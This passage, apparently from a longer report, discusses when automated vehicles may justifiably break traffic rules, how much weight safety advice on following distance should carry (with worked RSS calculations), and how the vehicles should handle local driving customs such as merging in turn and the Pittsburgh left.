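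The car at the junction meets all of these conditions if the far side is empty. A car that speeds because its passenger is late for a flight does not, because missing a flight isn't the kind of harm the defence covers. The case is harder if the passenger has chest pains. The harm is serious and perhaps imminent, but if an ambulance could arrive in three minutes, a jury might well decide that calling one was a reasonable alternative.

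The necessity defence is hard to build into software. A judge or jury decides whether it applies only after the breach, so no company can get approval in advance. The conditions also differ between states. Texas sets them out in its criminal code, while elsewhere they come from earlier cases. The defence also requires some knowledge of the harm the breach might do. D'Amato and colleagues warn that if a car swerves into a lane its sensors cannot cover, a court may find the swerve negligent.

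A company may lose the defence if its own car helped to cause the emergency, for example by approaching a row of parked vehicles too fast before a child runs out. D'Amato and colleagues argue that the car should still cross the line to avoid the child, and they are surely right. The earlier mistake is a reason to hold the company liable, but it doesn't justify hitting the child.

The defence also developed for people who had to choose under pressure, whereas a company's engineers have time to deliberate. D'Amato and colleagues expect courts to judge programming decisions by the standard of reasonableness that applies to human drivers. That would give engineers less leeway than drivers, because fewer choices are reasonable when someone has months to think instead of half a second.

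The philosopher Santoni de Sio (2017) applies the doctrine of necessity to harder cases, in which an accident is unavoidable and the vehicle can only choose which people or objects to hit. The doctrine and common sense both allow the car to speed up at the junction, because this leaves nobody worse off. They conflict when breaking the rule moves some of the danger to somebody else, which is most likely to happen on a pavement.

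### Pavements and crowds

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public how automated vehicles should treat several road rules. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses, which came from developers, insurers, lawyers, campaigners, police officers and private individuals. The commissions asked whether a vehicle's programming should let it mount the pavement if necessary, and 124 respondents answered.

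| Purpose of mounting the pavement | Respondents expressly in favour (of 124) |
|---|---|
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 (56%) |
| To avoid a collision | 64 (52%) |
| To keep traffic flowing | 46 (37%) |

These figures don't measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and many had a professional stake. Some of those not counted as supporters gave no clear answer rather than saying no. Making way for an ambulance won slightly more support than avoiding a crash, probably because of the speeds involved. A car can mount the kerb slowly to let an ambulance pass, and the Confederation of Passenger Transport, a bus and coach trade body, wanted a limit of about 5 km/h for this. A car that mounts the kerb to avoid a collision will often be travelling fast.

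Most supporters argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules, under which a driver would go onto an empty footway to avoid a child who has jumped into the road. One individual thought that programming a car never to do this would be immoral if someone was hurt because of that programming.

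Opponents doubted that swerving onto the pavement would work. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, wrote that on roads with a 30 mph limit, swerving would extremely rarely be the best course. People might step out of buildings or gardens beyond the sensors' view. Another respondent warned that the kerb might burst a tyre, which would leave the car out of control among pedestrians. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety pointed out that pedestrians, unlike the car's occupants, have nothing around them to absorb a crash. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80 per cent said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. One person asked how a deaf or blind pedestrian would know to get out of the way.

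The Commissions also asked whether it would be acceptable to program a vehicle never to mount the pavement, and the 119 people who answered were divided in much the same way. FiveAI, a developer, wanted the law to accept both vehicles that can mount the pavement and vehicles that never do. Volvo said that if a car cannot deal with the conflicts on a pavement, the pavement should lie outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive itself. A ban would need exceptions because, as several respondents noted, cars have to cross a pavement to reach a driveway.

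The most heated answers were about whether a vehicle could ever acceptably "edge through" a crowd of pedestrians, putting anyone who did not move at some risk of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly against this and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with restrictions. One called it a "crazy question". Others mentioned wheelchair users and blind people, who might not be able to move aside, and what it would mean to give a machine priority over people in a city street.

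Charles Fox, who applies game theory to encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, made the strongest case in favour. He argued that if a car always yields, people will learn to take priority every time and the car will never get anywhere. He concluded that it needs a credible threat, which it must carry out on very rare occasions. But Fox defined the threat as hitting people or imposing some other penalty on them, which could be much milder than an injury. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested increasingly strident alarms or, to provoke debate, a spray of water. It also distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them. Fox's argument supports edging forward, but it doesn't show that a car must put any pedestrian at risk of injury.

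Some respondents preferred to change the law for pedestrians by making it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, opposed any law that would stop people crossing where they wish. A group of rights-of-way managers added that most rural roads have no footway, so people have to walk in the road.

The Commissions concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum of developers and regulators modelled on a working group in Singapore. Singapore's technical guidance of January 2019 puts road rules in a hierarchy, with safety as the primary objective and traffic flow as the secondary one. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car. British drivers may do this under rule 129, which doesn't rank objectives.

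### Three proposals

In 2020 an expert group published twenty recommendations on automated vehicles for the European Commission. The fourth, as Reed and colleagues report it, calls for careful consideration of when such vehicles might be permitted not to comply with traffic rules, but it does not answer that question. The first sets a minimum safety standard: automated vehicles should at least not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. This standard doesn't settle whether a vehicle may break a rule in a particular case, because a fleet could halve injuries and still drive onto pavements without good reason.

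Reed and two of his four co-authors had helped write those recommendations, and their paper is an attempt to carry out the fourth. They studied speeding and mounting the kerb, using the Law Commissions' responses and informal conversations with specialists, and found no agreement on either. They concluded that writing new exceptions for automated vehicles would not be enough, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Training software on recorded driving would not be enough either, because dangerous situations are rare in recordings and software that has learned from examples cannot explain why an action was right.

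They propose an "ethical goal function" instead of new exceptions. This is a mathematical statement, written by people, of how good or bad different actions and outcomes are. An international body would design the framework. Each country's government would then set the values after public consultation, and could revise them as evidence came in. The vehicle would use its sensor data to estimate the score of each available action, and take the one that scored highest. It would break a traffic rule when doing so scored better than complying. Its owner could not alter the function, and the vehicle would switch to the next country's version at the border.

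Reed and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary utilitarianism, in which only an action's results matter. Their function could also depend on who acts, how they act, and how the event unfolds. For example, a government might decide that injuring someone on the pavement is worse than causing the same injury to someone who has stepped into the road.

Under the proposal, elected ministers would set the weights, which answers an objection to letting companies weigh traffic law against other goals. But Reed and colleagues do not supply a function, and the numbers in it would be hard to choose. Suppose mounting the kerb would save an ambulance twenty seconds, with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody hidden behind a parked van. Someone has to decide how many seconds saved would justify that risk, and defend the figure in public after the first injury. Reed and colleagues also see problems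 in reserving the function for emergencies, because someone would have to define an emergency. But if the function runs all the time, the vehicle can reconsider any traffic rule at any moment.

D'Amato and colleagues, in Gerdes's group, take a stricter approach that starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car owes this duty to each road user separately, and it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. The car's second obligation is to actively avoid harm, and its third is to follow the traffic code.

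They draw boundaries around the car to make this usable in a planner. The duty of care envelope is the smallest distance from another road user that satisfies the legal duty, and it varies with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. The collision envelope lies inside it and covers contact plus a margin for sensor error. When someone comes within the duty of care envelope but no collision is likely, the car restores the gap within a reasonable time and obeys the traffic code throughout. If the planner can avoid a collision only by taking an illegal trajectory, that trajectory must keep everyone else outside the duty of care envelope and end with the car back within the law or in a safe state.

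In one example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into a two-lane American road with a double yellow line, where overtaking is illegal, and the car cannot stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian at a lower speed.

That last instruction is difficult to accept, because a swerve might save the pedestrian's life and leave the oncoming driver with a bruised shoulder. D'Amato and colleagues rule it out because they count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so that the software never trades one person's injuries against another's. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who drew on Ronald Dworkin's remark that "Rights trump utility". They also argue that cars cannot accurately predict the outcome of a collision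 several seconds ahead. This practical argument seems stronger for now, because a planner that predicts a bruised shoulder may cause a head-on crash. If predictions improved enough, the case against swerving would rest on rights alone, and a government that adopted a goal function might well choose the swerve.

The rule is also narrower than the defence it comes from. In Florida, that defence covers significant harm of any kind, not only collisions. D'Amato and colleagues would not let a car mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through. They also would not let it speed to hospital with a bleeding passenger, although they quote the judge in *Morris* with approval.

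### Experts and the slow cyclist

Most conflicts with traffic rules involve no emergency. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, about one such conflict. The specialists' fields ranged from motion planning to ethics and law. Each watched a short video in which an automated vehicle taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty at that moment.

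The interviewers asked what the road users would do next and why, and many of the experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason, such as safety, legal compliance, efficiency and comfort. They coded the interviews independently and then resolved disagreements by discussion.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. The only expert who said that it *should* stay behind was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles. Several said that it should overtake, arguing that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and makes the cyclist uneasy. Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking, because some were worried about the manoeuvre itself and others about the growing queue.

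Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strict compliance conflicts with legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should favour the practical course, provided that safety is fully maintained. The car should obey the law by default and depart from it only in carefully limited ways, when the law conflicts with something more important.

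The study is good evidence of how specialists reason, but weaker evidence for the guidelines. The sample was small, came largely from the researchers' own contacts and their referrals, and included only people working in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. Several experts would have the driver take over and overtake, which is impossible in a robotaxi without a driver. Another said that in Britain the car could overtake legally if the cyclist was doing less than 10 mph, so that expert treated the case as falling under an exception to the rule. Much also depends on the condition that safety be "fully maintained", because no safe passing zone is visible in the scenario.

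On the analysis of D'Amato and colleagues, the answer is simple. No collision is imminent, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

### Abuse and misjudgement

Permission to break rules in special cases may spread to ordinary ones. When the Law Commissions asked about speeding, Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. Fox reported that, in informal conversations, a car maker known for an assertive, masculine image had shown some interest in programming its cars to match that image when they encounter other road users. A permission that depends on "efficiency" or "comfort" is easy to stretch because nearly every breach saves somebody time.

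A company gains much less from a permission that applies only when a collision is imminent. Passengers do not pay more for a car that swerves, and few would want to ride in one that swerved often. Transport for West Midlands, a regional transport authority, suggested treating each use of the pavement to avoid a collision as a reportable event, open to independent investigation. If a fleet reported far more of these events than its competitors on the same streets, it would probably be creating some of the emergencies itself, for instance by driving too fast past parked cars.

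The vehicle may also misjudge whether it is in an emergency. Reed and colleagues point out that the law's leeway is useful only if the vehicle can tell, and that machine learning copes worst with unusual situations such as emergencies. False alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. If a fleet genuinely needed to swerve once in ten million miles, and its software wrongly detected such a need once every million miles, ten out of every eleven swerves would be unnecessary.

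The Metropolitan Police and others wanted to leave the decision to break a mandatory rule to a person in the vehicle. The police thought that software should always obey the law. This approach might work for a car at walking pace with an ambulance behind it, but it cannot work in an empty vehicle or in the second before a collision, when someone who has been reading would have to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel.

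A better answer is to consider how much harm each manoeuvre would do if the alarm were false. If the vehicle mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, crossing a line into an empty lane does almost no harm, but mounting a kerb at 30 mph could kill someone. The rule against endangering third parties therefore gives some protection against the vehicle's own mistakes, because it permits only breaches that would be fairly harmless even if the alarm were false. But sensors that mistake a shadow for a pedestrian may also miss a motorcyclist in the oncoming lane.

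Firm braking within the lane is usually lawful and should come first, as the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation told the Law Commissions. Unnecessary braking also carries risk. Reed and colleagues cite research by Noah Goodall, who found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as human-driven ones. He thought that where and when they stopped at junctions probably contributed.

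### Conditions for a justified breach

The 2020 expert group left others to work out when a vehicle may break a rule. Those who have tried disagree about whether convenience can justify a breach. Suryana and colleagues would let a car cross a line on the road to spare its passengers a long, slow drive, but D'Amato and colleagues would not. All of them could accept a breach that protects people from physical harm better than any lawful option would. D'Amato and colleagues make the planner look for a lawful trajectory first, Suryana and colleagues treat compliance as the default, and a goal function that put safety first would rank the breach above obeying only if the breach carried less risk.

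The breach must also not endanger bystanders. D'Amato and colleagues treat this as an absolute rule, and it follows from Suryana and colleagues' requirement that safety be fully maintained. Reed and colleagues do not insist on it, since a government could write a function that accepted a small risk to one person to remove a large risk to another. A breach that puts no one else at risk avoids this disagreement. Speeding up across an empty junction to escape a lorry meets that condition, but edging through a crowd at the risk of injuring someone does not.

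The car should return to compliance as soon as the danger has passed. Some participants in Reed and colleagues' study would have limited any speeding to five or ten seconds. The planning rule of D'Amato and colleagues is more exact. It requires the planner to find a way back to lawful driving, or to a safe stop, before it begins the breach.

Finally, the company must be able to explain what happened. Reed and colleagues want manufacturers to show after a crash how the car's choice followed from the public goal function, and a defendant who pleads necessity must show that there was no reasonable alternative. The car must therefore record what its sensors detected, which lawful trajectories the planner considered, and why it rejected them.

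## How much weight should safety advice carry?

Cars depart from safety advice more routinely than they break a rule in an emergency, such as by crossing a solid line to save a pedestrian. On a busy motorway, a car may spend most of its journey closer to the vehicle ahead than the official handbook recommends, without committing an offence. Its engineers have to decide how much weight the recommended gap should carry, and what the car should give up to keep it.

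Suppose an automated vehicle and the car ahead of it are both travelling at 30 metres per second (m/s), which is 67 mph or 108 km/h. How far back should the automated vehicle stay?

### Law and advice at 30 m/s

Traffic law seldom sets a following distance in numbers. In California, drivers must not follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" for the speed, the traffic and the road (Justia, *CA Veh Code § 21703*, 2024). In Germany, the gap must normally be long enough for a driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, according to the rule quoted in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022). A few codes do set a distance. A Turkish regulation cited in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* (Dikilitaş and Sayar, 2026) requires vehicles travelling in groups to keep a gap in metres of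 at least half their maximum speed in km/h. At 108 km/h that is 54 m, or 1.8 seconds.

Official advice is more exact but less consistent. Rule 126 of the Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads (60 m at 67 mph) and at least double that in the wet. It also advises drivers never to get closer than their overall stopping distance. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reprints the Code's figures of 73 m at 60 mph and 96 m at 70 mph, so the stopping distance at 67 mph is about 89 m. This is longer than the two-second gap because it lets a driver stop even if the vehicle ahead halts instantly, whereas the two-second gap is enough only if that vehicle also needs some distance to stop.

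Other countries and industries use other figures. Bogdoll and colleagues write that a three-second gap is recommended in the United States. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a paper on adaptive cruise control, reports that the German motoring club ADAC advises 1.8 seconds. It also cites ISO 15622, an international standard for cruise control, with a range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

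### A minimum gap from first principles

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a way to calculate the gap. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. They wanted cars using RSS never to cause a crash, but also to drive fast enough not to block traffic.

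For a car following another in a single lane, the model uses the quantities below. The values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$, $v_f$ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 30 m/s each |
| $\rho$ | Response time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| $a$ | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| $b_r$ | Least braking that the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² |
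| $b_f$ | Hardest braking that the front car might apply | 8 m/s² |

The calculation assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it might, at the worst moment, while the rear car is still accelerating. During the response time, the rear car covers $v_r\rho = 15$ m at its original speed, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 = 0.4$ m because it is accelerating. By then its speed is $u = v_r + a\rho = 31.5$ m/s, and braking to a stop takes another $u^2/(2b_r) = 124.0$ m. The front car stops in $v_f^2/(2b_f) = 56.3$ m. The gap has to make up the difference:

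$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

If the sum is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here the sum is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because once the front car brakes, it is slower than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and each response either restores a safe gap or ends in a stop without a collision. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than 8 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) analyses the same rule using formal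 verification, in which engineers prove properties of a system mathematically.

The required gap depends heavily on the braking figures. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², it needs only 42 m, and if it can match the front car's 8 m/s², it needs 21 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 139 m. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a vehicle that assumed the car ahead might have race-car brakes would keep extremely long gaps, which would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking values, since these values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

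The formula can also give too short a gap. Its proof requires the rear car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the front car's hardest braking. If those two figures are swapped, as when a car follows a heavily loaded lorry, the formula gives a gap of zero, even though the car would get about 2.4 m closer to the lorry before its better brakes took effect. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) therefore analyses collisions during the response time separately.

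The next table compares the recommended gaps. For each gap, the last column shows the hardest the front car can brake without the rear car hitting it, if the rear car responds and brakes as in the example.

| Basis of the gap | Seconds | Metres at 30 m/s | Hardest braking covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest gap in ISO 15622 | 0.8 | 24 | 3.9 m/s² |
| ADAC advice and the Turkish rule | 1.8 | 54 | 5.3 m/s² |
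| Highway Code, two seconds | 2.0 | 60 | 5.7 m/s² |
| Longest gap in ISO 15622 | 2.2 | 66 | 6.1 m/s² |
| RSS with the values above | 2.8 | 83 | 8.0 m/s² |
| Highway Code, stopping distance | 3.0 | 89 | 8.9 m/s² |
| American three-second advice | 3.0 | 90 | 9.1 m/s² |

If the front car did brake at 8 m/s², a rear car that had kept the two-second gap would hit it at nearly 14 m/s, or about 30 mph. So a vehicle with brakes as weak as the example assumes can follow the advice and still be too close.

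### The gaps that drivers leave

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* reports that human drivers typically keep a gap of one to two seconds, which is 30 to 60 m in the example. Official counts are a little more favourable. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) show that 75 per cent of cars in the left lane of motorways in England and Wales were at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead in 2024. The Department for Transport (2019) earlier reported 74 per cent. These figures include cars with nobody close ahead, so the share among drivers who are following someone is probably lower.

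Bogdoll and colleagues used recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo in six American cities to score how closely drivers followed the advice to keep a three-second gap. They divided each driver's gap to the vehicle ahead by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. Drivers with no vehicle ahead within that distance scored 1. The average score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers followed the advice strictly, and almost 80 per cent scored at least 0.75, which at 30 m/s means a gap of at least 67.5 m. Compliance with speed limits, scored in a similar way, averaged 0.967. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that heavier penalties for speeding may explain part of the difference.

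British motorways show the opposite pattern. In free-flowing traffic, 44 per cent of cars exceeded the speed limit, while only 25 per cent of those in the left lane followed the vehicle ahead by less than the advised two seconds. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it does not support the idea that drivers always take law more seriously than advice. A planner that copied human drivers would not learn which rules are binding.

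### When another driver takes the gap

Drivers are more likely to move into a gap when it is long. *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* (2022) examined about 18,500 cases in which a car moved in ahead of a truck, and found that cut-ins became more likely when the gap ahead of the truck exceeded 23.5 m. The driver behind is often left with a short gap. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* found that, on one freeway section with an average speed of 26 m/s, a lane change cut the median time gap of the driver behind from 2.81 to 1.17 seconds.

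Suppose the automated vehicle keeps a gap of 83 m and a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of it. The vehicle is now 39 m behind its new leader, 44 m short of the minimum. If it slows by 2 m/s, to 28 m/s, it restores the gap in 22 seconds and its passengers arrive only about a second and a half later. But if somebody cuts in every 22 seconds, the vehicle has to stay at 28 m/s indefinitely, with faster traffic queuing behind it or overtaking.

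A planner that applied the single-lane RSS response to the car now in front of it would instead brake at 4 m/s² until it had slowed to about 25 m/s, at the risk of being hit from behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that the rear car is not responsible for a collision caused by another driver's reckless cut-in. Even so, the planner has to choose how to recover from the cut-in.

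Drivers may also treat automated vehicles differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles with 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The median gap between the entering car and the one behind was 7.58 m for Waymo vehicles and 9.57 m for human drivers, and the difference persisted at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo vehicles, and in 91 per cent of the Waymo cases the entering car was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo vehicle, so the gap was not closing at that moment. The study does not show that drivers cut in more often ahead of Waymo vehicles.

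### How advice acquires legal force

A company cannot ignore safety advice just because a breach is not an offence. According to LexisNexis' *Road traffic accidents*, British courts start from the Highway Code when they assess a driver's negligence, and they may count a breach of it as evidence. Compliance with the Code is not a complete defence to a claim of negligence, as *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* (2024) notes.

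Advice carries less weight where people could hardly have followed it. In *Lac and others v Clayton*, the judge found it far from obvious how the injured men could have followed the Code on a flyover. A company could argue something similar if its vehicle lost its gap two seconds before a crash, but not if the vehicle had chosen to follow at 45 m for ten minutes, and the vehicle's own records would prove how close it was. The company could argue that the vehicle's brakes made 42 m sufficient, but that would be difficult after a collision that suggests one of its assumptions was wrong.

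Technical standards shape those assumptions. In 2022, IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published standard 2846. According to IEEE, it lists the foreseeable scenarios and reasonable assumptions that developers must at least consider when they build safety models for automated driving. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that the assumptions concern how other road users move, and that they should make a vehicle safer without constraining it unnecessarily. For a following car, one such assumption is how hard the car ahead might brake. Developers still have to choose the number, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on selecting and validating such values (IEEE, 2024).

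Standards like this are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator makes them binding. But a developer who ignored one would have to explain to a court why its own assumptions were reasonable. British judges had a similar test long before the standard. In *Upson* (1949), quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Vulnerable road users* (2021), Lord Uthwatt said that drivers need not anticipate every folly, but may not disregard what experience teaches about common ones. Under that test, drivers should allow for other vehicles cutting in, because it is common.

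A regulator can go further and make advice a condition of a permit. If a permit required a two-second gap, a company whose vehicles followed more closely could lose its permission to operate, though a human driver who did the same might commit no offence. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, report a British government proposal to test automated lane-keeping systems for compliance with relevant traffic rules. They also ask how rule 161 of the Highway Code, on using all mirrors effectively, should apply to a vehicle whose sensors can detect what is directly behind it. Permit conditions need careful drafting, because turning every "should" in the Code into a requirement would oblige companies to fit mirrors even to vehicles that don't need them.

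### Advice as a veto

A planner can use advice as a veto by discarding every trajectory that departs from it. Cai and colleagues' language-model system does roughly this when it labels actions as safe. A veto is easy to explain and check, and it stops the planner from giving up a little safety for each small gain in comfort.

A strict requirement to keep a 60 m gap fails as soon as another car cuts in. For the next several seconds, no trajectory can provide that gap, so the planner has no permitted option. Engineers must therefore add a fallback, which may control the vehicle much of the time on a busy motorway.

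The problem is worse when joining the motorway. To leave 60 m both ahead and behind, a car 4.5 m long needs a space of about 125 m. If the nearest lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour at 30 m/s, the average gap is only about 50 m. A vehicle that follows the advice strictly may reach the end of the slip road without finding a large enough gap and have to stop. It then obstructs everyone behind, and at 3 m/s² it needs ten seconds and 150 m to get back up to 30 m/s. In that case, following the advice has put it in more danger than accepting a shorter gap would have. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a similar policy, under which a car changes lane only if nobody else would have to adjust, because it would block traffic in most societies.

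### Advice as a tie-breaker

Another policy is to consult safety advice only when choosing between lawful options. Ranking advice below the law seems right. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* would have a car veer across lane lines to avoid a crash if this caused no other collision, but crossing a solid line just to regain 10 m of following distance would be hard to defend.

Journey time and comfort are hard to rank against safety advice. If advice ranks above them, the planner always picks the lawful trajectory that follows the advice most closely, however slow it is. Unlike a veto, this ranking leaves the vehicle an option when another car cuts in, but the vehicle may still wait at the end of the slip road. If advice ranks below them, it affects the choice only between trajectories that are equally quick and comfortable, and such ties hardly ever occur.

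Suppose the vehicle can follow the car ahead at 60 m or 10 m. With the shorter gap, it arrives 1.7 seconds sooner, so a planner that puts journey time first chooses 10 m. At that distance it would hit the car ahead if that car braked hard, even with equally good brakes, because it travels 15 m before it responds. No explicit rule in California forbids a 10 m gap. A court would probably find it neither reasonable nor prudent, but a planner that checks only explicit rules would classify it as lawful, and someone might be killed before a court ruled otherwise.

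### Advice as a cost

The planner can also attach a penalty to each metre by which the gap falls short. It then always has an option, and can accept a short gap on the slip road and lengthen it afterwards. Of the three policies, this one works best in traffic.

The weakness of a penalty is that other gains can outweigh it for a whole journey. Each cut-in costs the vehicle some time and makes it brake. If cars cut in mostly when the gap is longer than about 23 m, as they did with the trucks, a planner with a low penalty could score best by keeping the gap at 23 m permanently. The passengers would have a smooth ride, but with the weaker brakes in the example, the vehicle could not cope if the one ahead braked much harder than 3.9 m/s². Raising the penalty would make the vehicle wait on the slip road again.

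Engineers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum gap that the planner may not shorten to save time or improve comfort. With a half-second response and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², that minimum would be 42 m. Between 42 and 60 m, the planner would weigh the advice against time and comfort. The gap could fall below 42 m only briefly, after a cut-in or while joining traffic, and the vehicle would have to widen it again without braking sharply.

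The minimum gap has to change with road conditions. If rain cut the vehicle's guaranteed braking to 4 m/s² while the car ahead could still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum would rise to 83 m. The Highway Code's doubled gap of 120 m would be enough, but a planner that always kept a two-second gap would leave the vehicle 23 m too close.

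## When should a vehicle follow local custom?

A safe following distance depends on speed, brakes and the road surface, so a company can calculate it once and use it in any city. But who goes first when two lanes become one depends on what local drivers expect of each other, and so does whether the driver waiting opposite at a red light will turn across the vehicle's path when the light changes. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, in which 88 per cent agreed that there are unwritten rules on the road.

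Whether a vehicle should follow a local custom depends largely on how the custom relates to the law. Some customs settle a matter that the law leaves open, such as whose turn it is at a merge. In others, drivers give up their right of way, for example by letting an oncoming car turn left first. Still others, such as rolling through stop signs, are illegal.

### Merging in turn

Suppose an automated vehicle in Britain is in a lane that is about to close, beside a queue moving at 5 mph. No explicit rule gives either lane priority for the next space, and the Highway Code only recommends taking turns. If the drivers ahead are alternating, the vehicle can do the same without breaking any law.

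The vehicle can check whether the custom holds on this stretch of road by watching the cars in front. If the last six cars took turns, the driver alongside probably expects to let one car in. If several drivers in a row have closed the gap, the vehicle should wait for one who leaves a space. With a car every 8 metres, the queue moves up by one car every 3.6 seconds, so two refusals delay the vehicle by only about seven seconds.

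Tennant and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Jutras, who argues that people should not treat implicit rules, such as letting someone join a stream of traffic, as laws. A planner that follows this advice will move into a gap that a driver leaves, but will not force its way in if the driver closes it, even when it is clearly the vehicle's turn. When the vehicle is in the open lane, it should leave room for one car.

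The vehicle also has to move promptly. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University has spent long periods riding self-driving shuttle buses and filming how people respond to them. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), she says that when people make space for a vehicle, it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity. If it waits out of caution, a driver who has left a gap will probably close it, and the vehicle will lose its turn.

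### The Pittsburgh left

In south-western Pennsylvania, courteous drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. Drivers in Boston do the same, according to Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017). TribLIVE reports that drivers often turn left immediately and expect the oncoming traffic to wait, although that traffic has the right of way. Los Angeles Times' *Every city's drivers have quirks* (2021) calls the manoeuvre technically illegal but widespread.

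The law lets the waiting driver give up her own right of way, but it doesn't let the turning driver take it without checking that she is waiting. Suppose he needs four seconds to clear her lane. If she starts from 15 metres away and accelerates at 2 m/s², she reaches his path in 3.9 seconds. He therefore can't rely on speed to turn safely and depends on her decision to wait.

An automated vehicle going straight should therefore be ready to brake for an early left turn, even if its engineers disapprove of the custom. Spotlight PA reports that the Pittsburgh left caused major confusion for the driverless cars that arrived in the city in 2016, and that programmers eventually had to account for it.

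Offering the turn is different, because not every driver wants it. Spotlight PA quotes a newcomer to the city who tries to wave off the offer and finds that oncoming drivers get angry. An automated vehicle that waited at every green light would also delay the people behind it, some of whom would not know why.

If the automated vehicle is the one turning left, it needs a clear sign that the oncoming driver is waiting for it to turn. A stationary car is weak evidence, since its driver may just be slow to notice the green light. A driver who waits also cannot waive the rights of anyone else, such as a motorcyclist in the next lane or a pedestrian crossing the side street.

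Pittsburgh has since acted to protect those pedestrians. Pittsburgh City Paper reported in 2020 that new signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue gave pedestrians a three-second head start and encouraged drivers to turn left after the oncoming traffic had passed. In three seconds, a pedestrian walks about 4 metres into the road, into the path of a driver making an early left turn. A vehicle that had learned the custom of turning early from older recordings would work against the city's safety measure at that junction.

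### How automated vehicles misread people

Merging and turning both require a vehicle to recognize when someone is giving way. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, and two colleagues studied how well self-driving cars did this, using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from inside the cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the cars had particular trouble deciding when to give way and when to drive on.

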